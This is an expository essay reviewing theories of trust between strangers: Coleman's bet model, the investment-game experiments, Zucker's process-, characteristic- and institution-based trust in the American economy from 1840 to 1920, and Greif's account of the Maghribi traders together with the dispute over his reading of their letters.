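# How trust between strangers is produced: sociological theories and their application to AI systems

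## What it means to trust a stranger

Trust between strangers is people's willingness to put their money, property or safety in the hands of others whom they do not know and whose motives they cannot inspect. Much of modern life depends on it, since most purchases, taxi rides and hospital visits bring together people with no shared past. The early sociologists Émile Durkheim, Max Weber and Georg Simmel wrote about trust, and sociologists, economists and psychologists now study it with surveys, laboratory games and historical records. Some scholars explain trust between strangers by people's past or expected dealings with each other, and others by a shared background. A third group points to guarantees such as licences, contracts and insurance, and a fourth to people's confidence in large impersonal systems like money and medicine.

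A traveller walks into a shop in a town where she knows nobody. She likes a lamp that costs $100 and would be worth $120 to her, and the shopkeeper offers to post it to her home. She hands him her card. She does not know whether he will pack the lamp properly or post it at all, whether his terminal copies her card details, or even whether he owns the shop. With some effort she could check a few things while she is there, such as whether the lamp lights. But what matters most is what he does after she leaves, and she cannot check that in advance.

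### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In their review of the sociological literature, *Trust in Social Relations*, Schilke, Reimann and Cook (2021) define trust as the willingness of one party, the trustor, to become vulnerable to another, the trustee. The trustor presumes that the trustee will act in a way that serves the trustor's welfare, but has no control over what the trustee does. Each part of the definition excludes some cases. If a traveller buying a lamp tests it, pays cash and carries it out herself, she is hardly vulnerable. If she has it shipped but holds the shopkeeper's passport until it arrives, she has a good deal of control. If she expects him to cheat her but pays because she is desperate for a lamp, she takes a risk without trusting him.

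Trustworthiness is the trustee's actual disposition to honour trust, whether or not anyone trusts him. A swindler may attract many customers while a scrupulous shopkeeper has none. In *The Sociology of Trust*, Schilke, Reimann and Cook complain that researchers often conflate trust with trustworthiness and study trust far more. The distinction matters because more trust is not always better. People who trust too readily risk being exploited, while people who trust too little miss dealings that would have gone well.

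Reliance is weaker than trust. To rely on something is to count on it to behave in a certain way without assuming it has goodwill, as one relies on a shelf or on a rival's greed. In her 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust", the philosopher Annette Baier argued that only someone who trusts can be betrayed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular walks as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never agreed to tell them the time. Baier's test is stricter than the sociologists' definition, which leaves open why the trustee serves the trustor's welfare. A shopkeeper who posts the lamp only because he fears the police would satisfy that definition, but on Baier's view a traveller who counts on that fear is merely relying on him.

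Most trust in daily life is particularised, meaning that it is placed in a particular person, usually on a particular matter. Someone may trust a sister with the house keys but not with the car. Generalised trust is the expectation that most people, including strangers, deserve trust. Researchers usually measure it by asking survey respondents whether "most people can be trusted". Schilke and colleagues report three explanations for generalised trust. People may extrapolate from experience, especially early experience in the family (one study found that children trusted more when their mothers kept promises). They may also observe their own behaviour and conclude that they are trusting people. Genes also seem to play some part.

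What Schilke and colleagues call categorical trust, such as trust in nurses or in fellow countrymen, lies between these two. They think sociologists know strikingly little about it. The traveller's trust is probably closest to this kind, since she has some idea of what shopkeepers are like but cannot trust this one in particular and need not have a view of humanity at large.

### Trust as a bet

The American sociologist James Coleman, in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), treated the decision to trust as a bet. Let *p* be the probability that the trustee honours the trust, *G* what the trustor gains if he does, and *L* what she loses if he does not. Trusting pays when

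*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*,

which rearranges to *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). For the lamp, *G* is $20, the difference between what it is worth to her and what it costs, and *L* is the $100 she has paid. So *p* must be above 100/120, or about 0.83. At *p* = 0.8 the expected gain is $16 and the expected loss $20, and she should keep her card in her purse. At *p* = 0.9 she expects to gain $18 and lose $10, and should buy.

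A person can therefore refuse to trust without having a low opinion of anyone. The traveller could believe that four shopkeepers in five are honest and still be right to walk away, because the probability of honesty she needs depends on the ratio of loss to gain. Where the loss is fifty times the gain, as it may well be when a parent considers leaving a child with a stranger, *p* has to exceed 0.98. Raising *p* or reducing *L* can make trust worthwhile. If the traveller's card company would refund $80 of a failed purchase, *L* falls to $20 and *p* need only exceed one half, even though the shopkeeper is no more honest than before.

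Coleman's condition takes *p* as given, but it is hard to see how I could estimate it for a stranger. Schilke and colleagues name three sources of information, which they take from the political theorist Russell Hardin's theory of encapsulated interest. In this theory, I trust you because you have reason to take my interests into account. My evidence may be how you treated me before, the valuable future dealings with me that you stand to lose if you cheat, or a network we both belong to through which your reputation travels.

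None of this helps the traveller much. She has never bought from the man, she leaves tomorrow and he knows it, and she has met none of his other customers. She has to base her *p* on something else, perhaps signs that he is like her or a licence on the wall. Lewis and Weigert (1985) point out in *Trust as a Social Reality* that people buy a new appliance from a stranger without hesitation when he represents a corporation that offers a warranty, and sell a house to a stranger because the state will enforce the contract. In both cases people rely heavily on a third party. Coleman similarly set out, in a lecture of the early 1980s on Americans' declining trust in their institutions, to analyse first what it means to place trust and then simple systems of three parties instead of two.

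### The investment game

*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) describes an experiment in which students had to decide whether to trust a stranger without the support of reputation, contracts or punishment. The experimenters put students in two rooms, A and B, and gave each of them $10. Each student in room A could send any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $10 to an anonymous partner in room B. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much of the tripled sum to return. Each pair played only once, and the procedure was double-blind, so not even the experimenters could match a decision to a person.

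If A sends *M* and B returns *k*, A ends with 10 − *M* + *k* dollars and B with 10 + 3*M* − *k*. Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro (2015) explain in *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies* that if both care only about their own money, B does best to return nothing, however much A sends. A can work this out, and so sends nothing. Both end with $10, although they could have had $40 between them if A had sent everything.

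Real players behaved differently. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching summary of the experiment, 30 of the 32 people in room A sent money, and five of them sent the whole $10. The average across all 32 was $5.16. Of the 28 people in room B whose partners had sent more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than their partners had sent. On average, people in room A lost about fifty cents by trusting.

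By Coleman's condition, trusting these strangers was a slightly unwise bet, yet nearly everyone did it. If A hopes that B will return half of the tripled sum, sending *M* risks *M* to gain *M*/2, so *p* must exceed two thirds. If A hopes that B will return 2*M*, leaving both with equal amounts, the possible gain equals the possible loss, and *p* must still exceed one half. Only 12 of 28 recipients, or 43 percent, left their partners better off. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf and colleagues, 2006) quotes a survey of such experiments that put the return to trust at around zero. The paper adds that if players saw the game purely as an investment, they would keep making bad investments.

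A further 28 pairs played after reading a summary of what the first 32 had done. People in room A sent about as much as before, $5.36 on average, even though the summary showed how many partners had kept everything. People in room B returned more than before, $6.46 on average, so senders made an average profit of $1.10. The rise in returns was significant only at the 10 percent level, so it is weak evidence. Jiang and colleagues ran five successive groups, each after the first reading the previous group's record, to see whether behaviour would settle towards a shared norm. They found some movement that way, but it was weaker and more mixed than in the original data.

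The evidence that people are willing to send money is stronger. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) gathered 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. It is less clear what sending money measures. Someone in room A may be generous, or may enjoy turning $5 into $15 for somebody else. The economist James Cox tested this in 2004 with a version in which room B could not send anything back. People sent less than in the ordinary game, which suggests that the amount they ordinarily send reflects both kindness and trust. *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) repeated Cox's design online with participants in the United States and confirmed that result.

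The new experiment did not confirm Cox's other finding. He had found that people in room B returned less when the money reached them automatically than when a partner had chosen to send it, and took this as a sign that they were responding to an act of trust. In the new experiment, the difference was not significant. *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects* (Mayo, McCabe and Krueger, 2017) had already reported a similar result among online workers, where the finding of trust by the first player held up but the finding of reciprocity by the second did not. Berg and colleagues' conclusion that reciprocity is a basic element of human behaviour now looks less well supported than the finding that people send money to strangers.

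### Calculation, feeling or social fact

Coleman argues that to trust someone is to judge the odds and act on them. Lewis and Weigert think this describes prediction, not trust. "Trust begins where prediction ends", they write. Evidence about another person never adds up to certainty, and nobody has time to work through everything that could go wrong. At some point people stop looking for evidence and act as if the bad outcomes will not happen. Lewis and Weigert call this a leap, and take from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann the idea that its function is to reduce complexity. People make the leap partly because they assume that everyone else is making it too. For this reason, Lewis and Weigert treat trust as a property of groups and relationships, which a person in isolation would not need.

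Lewis and Weigert also insist that trust involves feeling. When doctors perform needless operations on elderly patients to collect federal payments, the public is much angrier than it would be about lawbreaking alone, because the doctors have exploited trust for profit. The traveller would probably be angrier at a shopkeeper who kept her lamp than at a postal van that crashed with it, though she loses $100 either way. Lewis and Weigert argue that trust without feeling would be a calculated risk, and trust without reasons would be blind faith. Everyday trust combines feeling and reasons.

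A defender of Coleman could reply that the pain of betrayal is a loss that can be included in *L*, and that the habit of not calculating may be a sensible way to save effort. This saves the formula, but once *L* may include any feeling, the condition fits almost every choice after the fact. The idea of a leap is similarly hard to test, because it is hard to say what observation would distinguish someone who has leapt from someone who merely holds a high *p*.

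The investment game is some evidence against Lewis and Weigert's view, but it does not settle the matter. Writing ten years earlier about the laboratory games of their day, they expected strangers with no prior social relationship to show little trust, and they argued that the experimenters were not really studying trust at all. Yet 30 of the 32 senders in the investment game sent money. Lewis and Weigert could answer that the senders were being kind or gambling, or that the players were not quite strangers. All the players in the first treatment were undergraduates at the University of Minnesota, and Berg and colleagues themselves thought that shared norms might have influenced the result.

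People's behavior does not always show whether they trust someone. Lewis and Weigert describe a police officer who obeys a superior's order to spy on his partner but trusts the partner throughout. Other people act as if they trust someone when they do not. Experimental games record what people do and surveys record what they say, and either can mislead, although the OECD working paper *Measures of interpersonal trust* found that the two kinds of measure correlate across countries. Neither shows why a particular person trusted a particular stranger. To explain that, sociologists have mostly studied changes in law, business and custom that left records, rather than laboratory experiments.

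## The American economy, 1840 to 1920: three ways of producing trust

In 1986 the American sociologist Lynne Zucker published "Production of Trust", a study of the United States economy between 1840 and 1920. She argued that Americans could at first trade with each other because they had dealt together before or came from similar backgrounds. Migration and business failure then made both scarcer, and formal arrangements such as licences, banks and regulation took their place. Bachmann and Zaheer later reprinted the study in *Landmark Papers on Trust*, alongside the essays by Baier and by Lewis and Weigert. Researchers still sort trust by Zucker's three sources: past dealings, similar backgrounds and formal arrangements.

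### What everyone takes for granted

Zucker took her idea of trust from Harold Garfinkel, an American sociologist who studied the unstated rules of everyday life. Garfinkel began with games. According to Möllering (2005), in *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism*, Garfinkel thought that a player has three expectations about a game's basic rules. She expects them to fix which moves are possible and to bind the other players, and she expects the other players to think the same. For Garfinkel, people trust each other when they deal with each other with these expectations.

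People seldom notice such expectations, so Garfinkel had his students violate them. Watson's *Constitutive Practices and Garfinkel's Notion of Trust* (2009) describes several of these "breaching" exercises. A student playing noughts and crosses would write a nought on a line instead of in a box. When a friend mentioned a flat tyre, a student would keep asking what he meant by that, as though this were ordinary conversation. Other students tried to bargain in shops with fixed prices. Quality Research International's *Researching the Real World* describes another exercise, in which students spent between 15 minutes and an hour behaving like boarders in their own homes. They used formal address, avoided anything personal and spoke only when spoken to.

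The people around them reacted with surprise, confusion and irritation, and often tried to explain the odd behaviour away so that normal life could continue. Watson distinguishes Garfinkel's basic rules from rules of preference. In mixed doubles at a tennis club, a man who hits the ball hard at a female opponent breaks a convention of club play, but everyone can see that he has played a shot. When a player in noughts and crosses writes a nought on a grid line, his opponent cannot tell whether he has moved at all.

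Buying and selling depend on basic rules too. When a customer hands a shopkeeper a coin, both must understand that this is a sale and not a gift or a deposit. Zucker defined trust, as quoted by Möllering, as "a set of expectations shared by all those involved in an exchange". This is quite different from trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. Two hagglers in a market may agree on the rules of haggling, which allow each to mislead the other about the price he would accept. Yet neither would leave his purse with the other. Zucker's definition comes close to the ordinary one only when the shared expectations include people keeping their side of a deal.

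Zucker also uses Garfinkel rather loosely. Watson insists that Garfinkel saw trust as a condition of any action that other people can understand, and he objects when sociologists treat it as an attitude that people have more or less of. Zucker asked how a society produces trust and what happens when one source of it is lost, which makes sense only if the amount of trust can vary.

### Where trust comes from and how far it reaches

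A farmer in Ohio in 1840 might bring butter to the village store and accept a credit in the storekeeper's ledger instead of cash, trusting him to honour it in the winter.

The farmer may trust the storekeeper because he has honoured every entry for ten years. Process-based trust comes from past or expected exchange, whether the trustor took part in it or only heard about it. Zucker wrote, in a passage quoted by Welter and Smallbone (2006), that people often obtain "a record of prior exchange" indirectly, or infer it from how earlier exchanges turned out. The farmer's neighbours may have told her about the storekeeper before she sold him anything. But this kind of trust extends only to people whose record she knows, so her ten years with him give her no grounds to trust the storekeeper in the next county.

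People can build process-based trust deliberately, but only slowly. Schilke and colleagues describe partners who begin with small exchanges and move on to larger ones as each side keeps its word. A newcomer might buy the store and hope that its customers stay, but can't buy ten years of shared history with them. A broken promise can destroy the trust, and so can the storekeeper's departure, because the farmer then has to start again with whoever takes over.

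Suppose the storekeeper is new, but he and the farmer are both German Lutherans. Characteristic-based trust comes from social similarity, such as a shared family background, ethnicity or religion. The farmer takes the storekeeper's background as a sign that they share an understanding of things like what a fair price is or when "after the harvest" means. Such trust extends to strangers, so it reaches further than trust based on personal history, but it stops at the edge of the group. An equally honest Irish Catholic storekeeper gets no benefit from it. People cannot change their ancestry, though they can convert, marry into a group or pretend to belong. The trust fails if people find that members of their own group cheat them as readily as outsiders do, and it becomes less useful if they have to trade mostly with other groups.

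Institution-based trust comes from formal arrangements. According to Möllering, Zucker's examples include membership of professions and associations, and intermediaries such as banks, bureaucracies and legal regulation. The farmer might accept a banker's draft from a man whose history and religion she does not know. Because her expectations concern the bank's procedures, they can hold across long distances and for many years. People can also create this kind of trust on purpose, for example by passing a statute, sitting an examination or paying for insurance. Bachmann and Inkpen (2007), in *Trust and Institutions*, write that institutions "mass-produce trust". The public shares the cost over time, so a trader who relies on the courts does not have to pay for them with each deal.

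Institution-based trust fails when the institution fails. If everyone knows that courts do not enforce contracts, a signature gives little reason to trust the signer. The trustor also needs some trust in the institution itself, as Möllering notes, so a farmer who doubts the bank will not want its draft. Zucker argued in 1977 that heavy enforcement may also weaken an established practice, because when people have to be punished for departing from it, others begin to wonder whether it deserves respect.

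Economists think courts and banks help mainly by making cheating less worthwhile. In Coleman's terms, they raise *p* or reduce *L*. In Möllering's reading, Zucker saw institutions primarily as systems of rules and meanings that give people common expectations. Two strangers who sign a standard bill of sale know which goods are changing hands and when payment is due, even if neither would ever go to court.

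### Migration, business failure and the new institutions

In 1840 about 17 million people lived in the United States, most of them in the countryside. Many of their dealings were with neighbours, and shared history and shared background could support much trade. Zucker argued that immigration, internal migration and business failure then undermined both.

Immigration made shared backgrounds less common. More than 30 million immigrants arrived over the next eighty years, bringing different languages, religions and ways of doing business. They could still trust people from their own communities. But a Polish labourer in Chicago might have a German landlord, an Irish foreman and a Yankee banker, and he could not rely on characteristic-based trust with any of them.

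Internal migration took people away from the places where their history was known. A family that moved from Ohio to Kansas left behind the people who knew whether it paid its debts, and had to deal with Kansas storekeepers and lenders whose records it did not know. Migrants also left relatives and fellow churchgoers behind, so they could lose both process-based and characteristic-based trust.

Business failures did similar damage to trade between firms. When a wholesaler's customer went bankrupt, the wholesaler lost the value of what he had learned about that customer as well as the money he was owed. Frequent failures also made the prospect of future dealings a weaker reason for honesty, because a merchant who might not be in business the next year had less to gain from keeping his suppliers' goodwill.

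Americans could build new relationships in their new towns, but each one took time, and the next move or bankruptcy could end it. Zucker argued that formal institutions came to produce much of the trust that personal relationships once had. One was the bureaucratic firm, with written rules and fixed offices. Its customers could deal with any clerk because they would all follow the same procedure. Another was the professional credential, which let clients judge a practitioner they had never met by the examinations he had passed. New York, for instance, began licensing certified public accountants in 1896.

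Banks and other financial intermediaries stood between savers and borrowers, so a saver no longer had to know who was using her money. Regulation gave shoppers some protection when they bought goods from distant factories. After Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906, for example, federal law prohibited false labels on medicine, even when the shopper had never heard of the manufacturer.

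### What the history can show about cause

Zucker's evidence was the historical record of the country's economic structure. The order of events fits her argument, since institutions grew as the population became more mobile and more mixed. But the evidence comes from one country, and railways, cities and large factories grew in the same eighty years. They would have increased the demand for banks and accountants even if the population had not become more mobile or mixed.

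The causation may also have run the other way. A family might be more willing to move to Kansas if it knew that a bank there would accept its draft and a court would enforce its contracts. Nobody surveyed Americans in 1840 or 1920 about whether they trusted each other. Historians have to infer trust from the institutions people used, so it is hard to tell whether those institutions produced trust or allowed people to manage without it.

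The timing is also open to some doubt. *Lawyers as Trusted Agents in Nineteenth-Century American Commerce* (2019) argues that fiduciary law and the norms that went with it significantly influenced the growth of American markets early in the nineteenth century. Such law obliges people who manage someone else's affairs to act loyally on that person's behalf. If the paper is right, merchants were relying on a legal institution before the largest waves of immigration. Zucker could still be right that disruption made institutions spread faster, but they cannot simply have filled a gap that opened after 1840.

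Zucker later tested part of the mechanism in scientific collaborations. In *Social Construction of Trust to Protect Ideas and Data in Space Science and Geophysics*, Zucker and Darby (1995) analysed a large number of interviews and found that scientists with a greater need for trust built more new institutions to support it, while those who already had such institutions built fewer. Zucker's account of the American economy requires the same pattern. But collaborating scientists can agree among themselves on who may use the data, whereas a country has no such direct way to respond to a shortage of trust. Somebody has to campaign for a licensing law, and an accountant who does so may mainly want fewer competitors.

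Bachmann and Inkpen place the United States, with Britain, among the countries with generally less institutional regulation, where businesspeople depend more on trust they build in person. In Germany, by contrast, powerful industry associations help to define the terms of business. This comparison raises a further difficulty for the argument that a mobile and mixed population creates a need for institutions, since that argument implies that American business would rely on them especially heavily. The comparison concerns recent decades and rests partly on Bachmann and Inkpen's contestable view that common law is a relatively weak institution, but it at least suggests that Americans never stopped relying on personal dealings.

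### Tests on firms

Some thirty years after her historical study, Zucker joined Schilke and others to study how the three sources of trust work in business today. In *Interorganizational trust production contingent on product and performance uncertainty* (2017), they used survey data on 392 buyer-seller relationships to examine whether each source works better or worse when the parties face more uncertainty about products and performance.

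High uncertainty favoured process-based trust production, while shared characteristics were relatively more effective when uncertainty was low. This seems plausible, because a buyer who orders an unfamiliar component wants to know what the supplier has done before, and a common background is little evidence that the supplier can make it. Less can go wrong with a routine order, so it may be enough that the two sides understand each other easily.

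Uncertainty made no significant difference to how well institutions produced trust. This is a little surprising, because institutions are supposed to exist to reduce uncertainty. Organization Studies' *Call for Submissions* (2022), for a special issue on trust, cites Zucker's own study in support of that view. Institutions might work about equally well in calm and uncertain conditions, or the survey might have been unable to detect a difference. The result does not contradict the historical argument, which was about uncertainty over who one's trading partners were, because buyers and sellers who already have a relationship know who they are dealing with.

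In *How managers can build trust in strategic alliances*, Meier, Lütkewitte and colleagues (2015) report a meta-analysis of 64 empirical studies of firms that cooperate on joint projects. They found that trust was strongly related to how well an alliance performed, and that process-based mechanisms mattered more for building trust than shared characteristics or institutions did. At first sight, the second finding weakens Zucker's claim that institutions have become so important.

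However, the studies covered only alliances that firms had formed, so they left out managers who could not trust each other enough to sign an agreement. If courts and contract law mainly help strangers begin doing business, a study of existing alliances will miss much of their effect, because the partners have already begun to learn about each other directly.

The meta-analysis also found that prior ties between partners had a weaker effect than expected, although they look like the plainest case of process-based trust. Perhaps partners' conduct during an alliance matters more than their earlier dealings. Meier and colleagues also concluded that researchers do not understand well how safeguards affect trust. A contract clause that penalises late delivery may reassure one partner and offend another, and an average over many alliances could hide both reactions.

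### When institutions matter most

Bachmann and Inkpen think institutions matter most in certain situations, most clearly at the start of a relationship. They describe a manager whose firm has just assigned her to a joint venture. She knows little about her counterparts, but she knows the agreement gives her firm legal recourse if the other firm breaks its terms. This makes her more willing to take the first risk. As she gets to know her counterparts, the legal safeguards have less influence on what she does.

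Bachmann and Inkpen use this to challenge a common account by the management scholars Roy Lewicki and Barbara Bunker, in which business partners begin by calculating each other's incentives, then learn about each other and may finally come to identify with each other. They reply that this account describes places with weak institutions, where personal dealings may be the only way to build trust. Where law and regulation are strong, as in Germany, partners can rely on those first and turn to personal trust later, when more is at stake.

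Bachmann and Inkpen also expect institutions to matter more when people have to act quickly. A firm making a one-off purchase of a simple product has no time to get to know the seller, and hardly needs to. It only needs to trust the seller to fulfil the contract, and a working legal system can usually provide that trust.

Bachmann and Inkpen's last case, the unusual transaction, is less convincing. Their example is the Holocaust memorial in Berlin, which brought together architects, politicians, religious groups and construction firms with no routine for working together. They say politically legitimate procedures and the participants' reputations helped to establish trust. But reputation is a record of past conduct, and Zucker would count trust based on it as process-based. The survey of buyers and sellers also found that uncertainty favoured process-based trust, and unique products usually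 involve uncertainty. Bachmann and Inkpen offer all these claims as propositions for others to test, so the memorial only illustrates the idea.

### Mixed sources and missing trust

The memorial also shows how hard it is to separate the three sources of trust. Bachmann and Inkpen treat a company's reputation as an informal institution because it makes the company's behaviour more predictable to everyone. They also cite Coleman's example of Antwerp diamond dealers, who share a standard code of business and watch each other closely, so that a member can hardly cheat. A dealer who trusts another member may be relying on their common membership, the other's record or the community's rules, and might not be able to tell which.

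A contract can be just as ambiguous. Bachmann and Inkpen observe that two partners may sign one merely to formalise a personal relationship where courts are weak, while the same document can connect their deal to rules that everyone accepts where courts are strong. Researchers therefore can't tell how much institution-based trust there is by counting contracts. Zucker's categories are still useful for asking what would happen if one source of trust disappeared. For example, if the Antwerp dealers kept their code but admitted outsiders, one could see how much of their trust had depended on common membership.

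The more serious objection is that institutions may replace trust. A buyer who counts only on a supplier's fear of the courts is, in Baier's terms, relying on the supplier rather than trusting him. The Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi calls this kind of expectation assurance. On this view, Zucker's history might describe Americans learning to trade without trusting each other.

Bachmann and Inkpen answer, drawing on Luhmann, that contract law works best when it stays in the background and both sides know only vaguely that penalties exist. It shapes what they expect of each other long before any dispute, and repeatedly mentioning lawyers spoils the relationship. In *The Trust/Control Duality* (2005), Möllering goes further, arguing that trust and control presuppose and help to create each other, though neither can be reduced to the other. Some evidence suggests that formal arrangements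 leave room for trust. In *Uncertainty in interorganizational collaboration and the dynamics of trust* (2018), Latusek and Vlaar studied firms that developed software together and found that partners sometimes had to accept risks without calculating them.

Whether an institution replaces trust seems to depend on how much risk it leaves. If an escrow agent holds a buyer's money until she has inspected the goods, she has little need to trust the seller, though she must trust the agent. A medical licence leaves more risk, because a patient who knows that her surgeon has trained must still trust him to take care while she is unconscious. Zucker counted both credentials and financial intermediaries as sources of institution-based trust, so the growth of such institutions between 1840 and 1920 is not enough to show that strangers came to trust each other more. In many cases they may have moved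 their trust from the trading partner to a third party, and the sociologist Susan Shapiro warned in 1987 that these guardians of trust need watching too.

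## Medieval long-distance merchants: trust from history, networks and expected future dealings

For Zucker, process-based trust extends only to people whose record the trustor knows. In the eleventh century, a group of Jewish merchants knew the records of people hundreds of miles away. Historians call them the Maghribi traders, after the Maghrib, the part of North Africa west of Egypt. They traded through ports under Muslim rule, such as Palermo and Alexandria. Many of their letters survive because a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo, had a storeroom, the Geniza, for old papers that might contain the name of God. Most of the papers are religious, but thousands concern family and business affairs.

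The economist Avner Greif used the letters to explain how these merchants could trust agents overseas. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), he argued that they relied on reputation within a group he called a coalition. In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993), he developed the theory of how such a group could keep agents honest.

### The merchant and his agent

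Suppose a merchant in Fustat ships pepper to Palermo and asks an agent there to sell it. The price depends on things the merchant cannot see, such as how many other ships arrived that week. If the agent sends back less money than expected, the merchant can't tell whether the market was poor or the agent kept some of the proceeds. The agent might also neglect the sale or disappear with the pepper. The merchant could avoid these risks by travelling with his goods, but then he could trade in only one place at a time. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, quotes a trader on the need for agents: "people cannot operate without people".

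About three quarters of the Maghribis' agency relations were what historians call formal friendships, in which two merchants handled each other's goods without pay. These gave the merchants little legal protection, because Jewish law treated an unpaid agent as a messenger, who was generally not liable for lost goods if he had followed his instructions. The traders knew of contracts that would have protected them better but mostly did not use them.

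Greif argues that an agent who cheated one merchant risked losing the business of others too. The traders wrote to each other constantly, about people as well as prices, so merchants in other ports would hear of the cheating and stop using him.

### When honesty pays

A calculation shows why this matters. Let *v* be an agent's gain from each future deal with a merchant, and *g* his one-time gain from cheating. Let *d*, the discount factor, be what one coin from the next deal is worth to him today. It lies between 0 and 1 because he would rather have money now and the relationship may end before the next deal.

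If the merchant never again deals with an agent who cheats him, cheating costs the agent *dv* from the next deal, *d*²*v* from the one after, and so on. This series adds up to *dv*/(1 − *d*). Honesty therefore pays when

*dv*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *g*.

If *v* = 10, *d* = 0.8 and *g* = 60, the merchant's future trade is worth 8/0.2 = 40 to the agent, so he does better to cheat. If the agent works for two such merchants, and both will drop him if he cheats either, he would lose 80 to gain 60. He therefore stays honest, although neither merchant pays him more and his character is the same. In Coleman's terms, each merchant has reason to assign a high *p* without knowing anything about the agent's conscience.

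The result depends on the agent being able to cheat only one merchant at a time. If he holds goods from both and takes everything, he gains 120 and loses 80. Adding more merchants would not help, because the gain and the loss would rise in proportion. Shunning deters an agent only if much of the business he stands to lose comes from people whose goods he does not currently hold.

### Why uninvolved merchants would shun a cheat

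It is less obvious why a merchant should give up a capable agent who has never cheated him. Greif explains this by what merchants expect of each other, without assuming that they act out of solidarity or think the agent has a bad character. In his model, all agents are equally inclined to cheat.

If every merchant expects the others to shun a known cheat, anyone who hires the cheat will be his only customer. The cheat will again weigh 40 in future trade against 60 in stolen goods. To keep him honest, the merchant would have to raise *v*, the value of each deal to the agent, to 15. An agent in good standing has two merchants' business to lose, so he stays honest if each deal is worth 7.5 to him. Because the cheat costs twice as much per deal, a purely selfish merchant will avoid him, which confirms what the others expected.

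But another set of expectations would be just as stable. If merchants expect each other to ignore cheating that doesn't affect them, a cheat keeps his remaining customers and has as much to lose by cheating again as anyone else. Only the merchant he cheated has a reason to drop him. Greif calls the first set of expectations collectivist and the second individualistic. Since both are stable, we cannot tell from theory alone which the Maghribis held.

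The theory also has a weak point if replacing an agent takes time and money. When no one else has heard about the theft, even the victim may have little reason to dismiss the thief, because a new agent would be no more honest by nature. An agent who foresees this has less to fear from stealing. The threat of dismissal remains credible if other merchants hear about the theft, or if victims are angry enough to punish a thief at their own expense.

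### Encapsulated interest and embeddedness

Hardin's theory of encapsulated interest describes the merchant's position well, because the merchant trusts an agent who has reason to take his interests into account. Cook explains in *Trust in Society* that the reason may be affection, but is often simply that the agent wants the relationship to continue.

In the calculation above, two of the kinds of evidence in Hardin's theory have a value. Future dealings with one merchant are worth 40 to the agent, and the wider network raises the amount at stake to 80. Past dealings show only how the agent has behaved so far, perhaps with smaller sums. Schilke and colleagues suggest that people rely on the network especially when they have little direct experience of each other and are unsure whether they will deal again.

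Khallūf ben Mūsā, a Maghribi trader in Palermo, sold pepper belonging to Yeshū'ā ben Isma'īl at a low price and later sold his own for more. He shared the extra profit with Yeshū'ā, although he had no legal duty to do so and already planned to limit their dealings. Greif thinks Khallūf was protecting his reputation with other traders in the network. If so, he took Yeshū'ā's interests into account mainly to preserve his relationships with those other traders.

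The letters seldom show whether a merchant trusted his agent in Baier's stricter sense or merely relied on the agent's self-interest. Men who had handled each other's goods for twenty years may well have acted from both goodwill and self-interest, but they would have written in friendly terms even if self-interest were their only motive.

The American sociologist Mark Granovetter allowed for this mixture in "Economic Action and Social Structure" (1985). He thought that personal relations and the networks they form produce most of the trust in economic life. He thought economists put too much weight on contracts and penalties, and others put too much on a general morality that people carry into every deal. People prefer partners they have dealt with before because experience easily gives them detailed information, and because such partners want more business. Over time, business ties also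 acquire social obligations. Granovetter called this the embeddedness of economic action in social relations.

Formal friendship is close to what Granovetter had in mind, since the traders chose personal ties over stronger contracts. He also warned that personal relations create better opportunities for fraud, because it is easiest to steal from someone who trusts you. His claim is that networks do more than law or morality to make people honest, which can be true even if some people in them cheat.

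### The dispute over the letters

The economic historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie think Greif misread the evidence. In *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital* (2011), they argue that none of his examples shows that a coalition existed. They say the traders used courts to enforce agency agreements and combined law with reputation much as European merchants did. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped to enforce contracts informally, but deny that it was exclusive or had a clearly defined membership.

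Greif's 2012 reply examines five cases in detail. In one, someone accused Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. Abūn complained to a former associate that no one had been "repudiated as much as I have". Greif says his critics treated the accusation as a matter for a court of law and the damage to Abūn's reputation as a side effect. He answers that the word they read as "court", *majlis*, can mean any place where people gather, including the reception hall of a house.

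The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, concluded that Abūn cleared himself of the charge but had little success in keeping his associates or finding new ones. This supports Greif on the main point, since people whom Abūn had not harmed avoided him. It also shows a drawback of punishment by reputation, because the accusation continued to hurt Abūn after he had answered it.

Scholars disagree about how to classify another case, from around 1040. Ya'qūb ibn 'Allān, a merchant in Fustat, claimed that his Tunisian agent Yaḥyā ben Mūsā had failed to send him the proceeds of a sale. Yaḥyā wrote that people had turned against him and that those who owed him money were withholding it. According to Greif, Edwards and Ogilvie argued that this hostility had nothing to do with agency, that the unpaid money belonged to the estate of Yaḥyā's father, and that the case shows the legal system at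 work. Greif replies that one man appears in the documents under two names, which his critics missed, and that the court appeal and the hostility were part of the same dispute.

After appealing to the court several times without getting his money, Ya'qūb threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yaḥyā had done. Greif sees this as proof that reputation was the real sanction. But Ya'qūb would hardly have kept returning to a court he thought useless, and going to court also made an accusation public. The leader of the Jewish community in North Africa comforted Yaḥyā by telling him that Ya'qūb had behaved like this before and that people remembered, so a trader who made false accusations could evidently damage his own reputation too.

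Greif also finds at most four legal disputes over agency between Maghribis in all the sources his critics cite. In a main collection of 745 documents, at most six court papers might concern such a dispute. By contrast, he knows of 13 legal cases about the estates of agents who died abroad, even though each agent left only one estate and made many deals in his lifetime.

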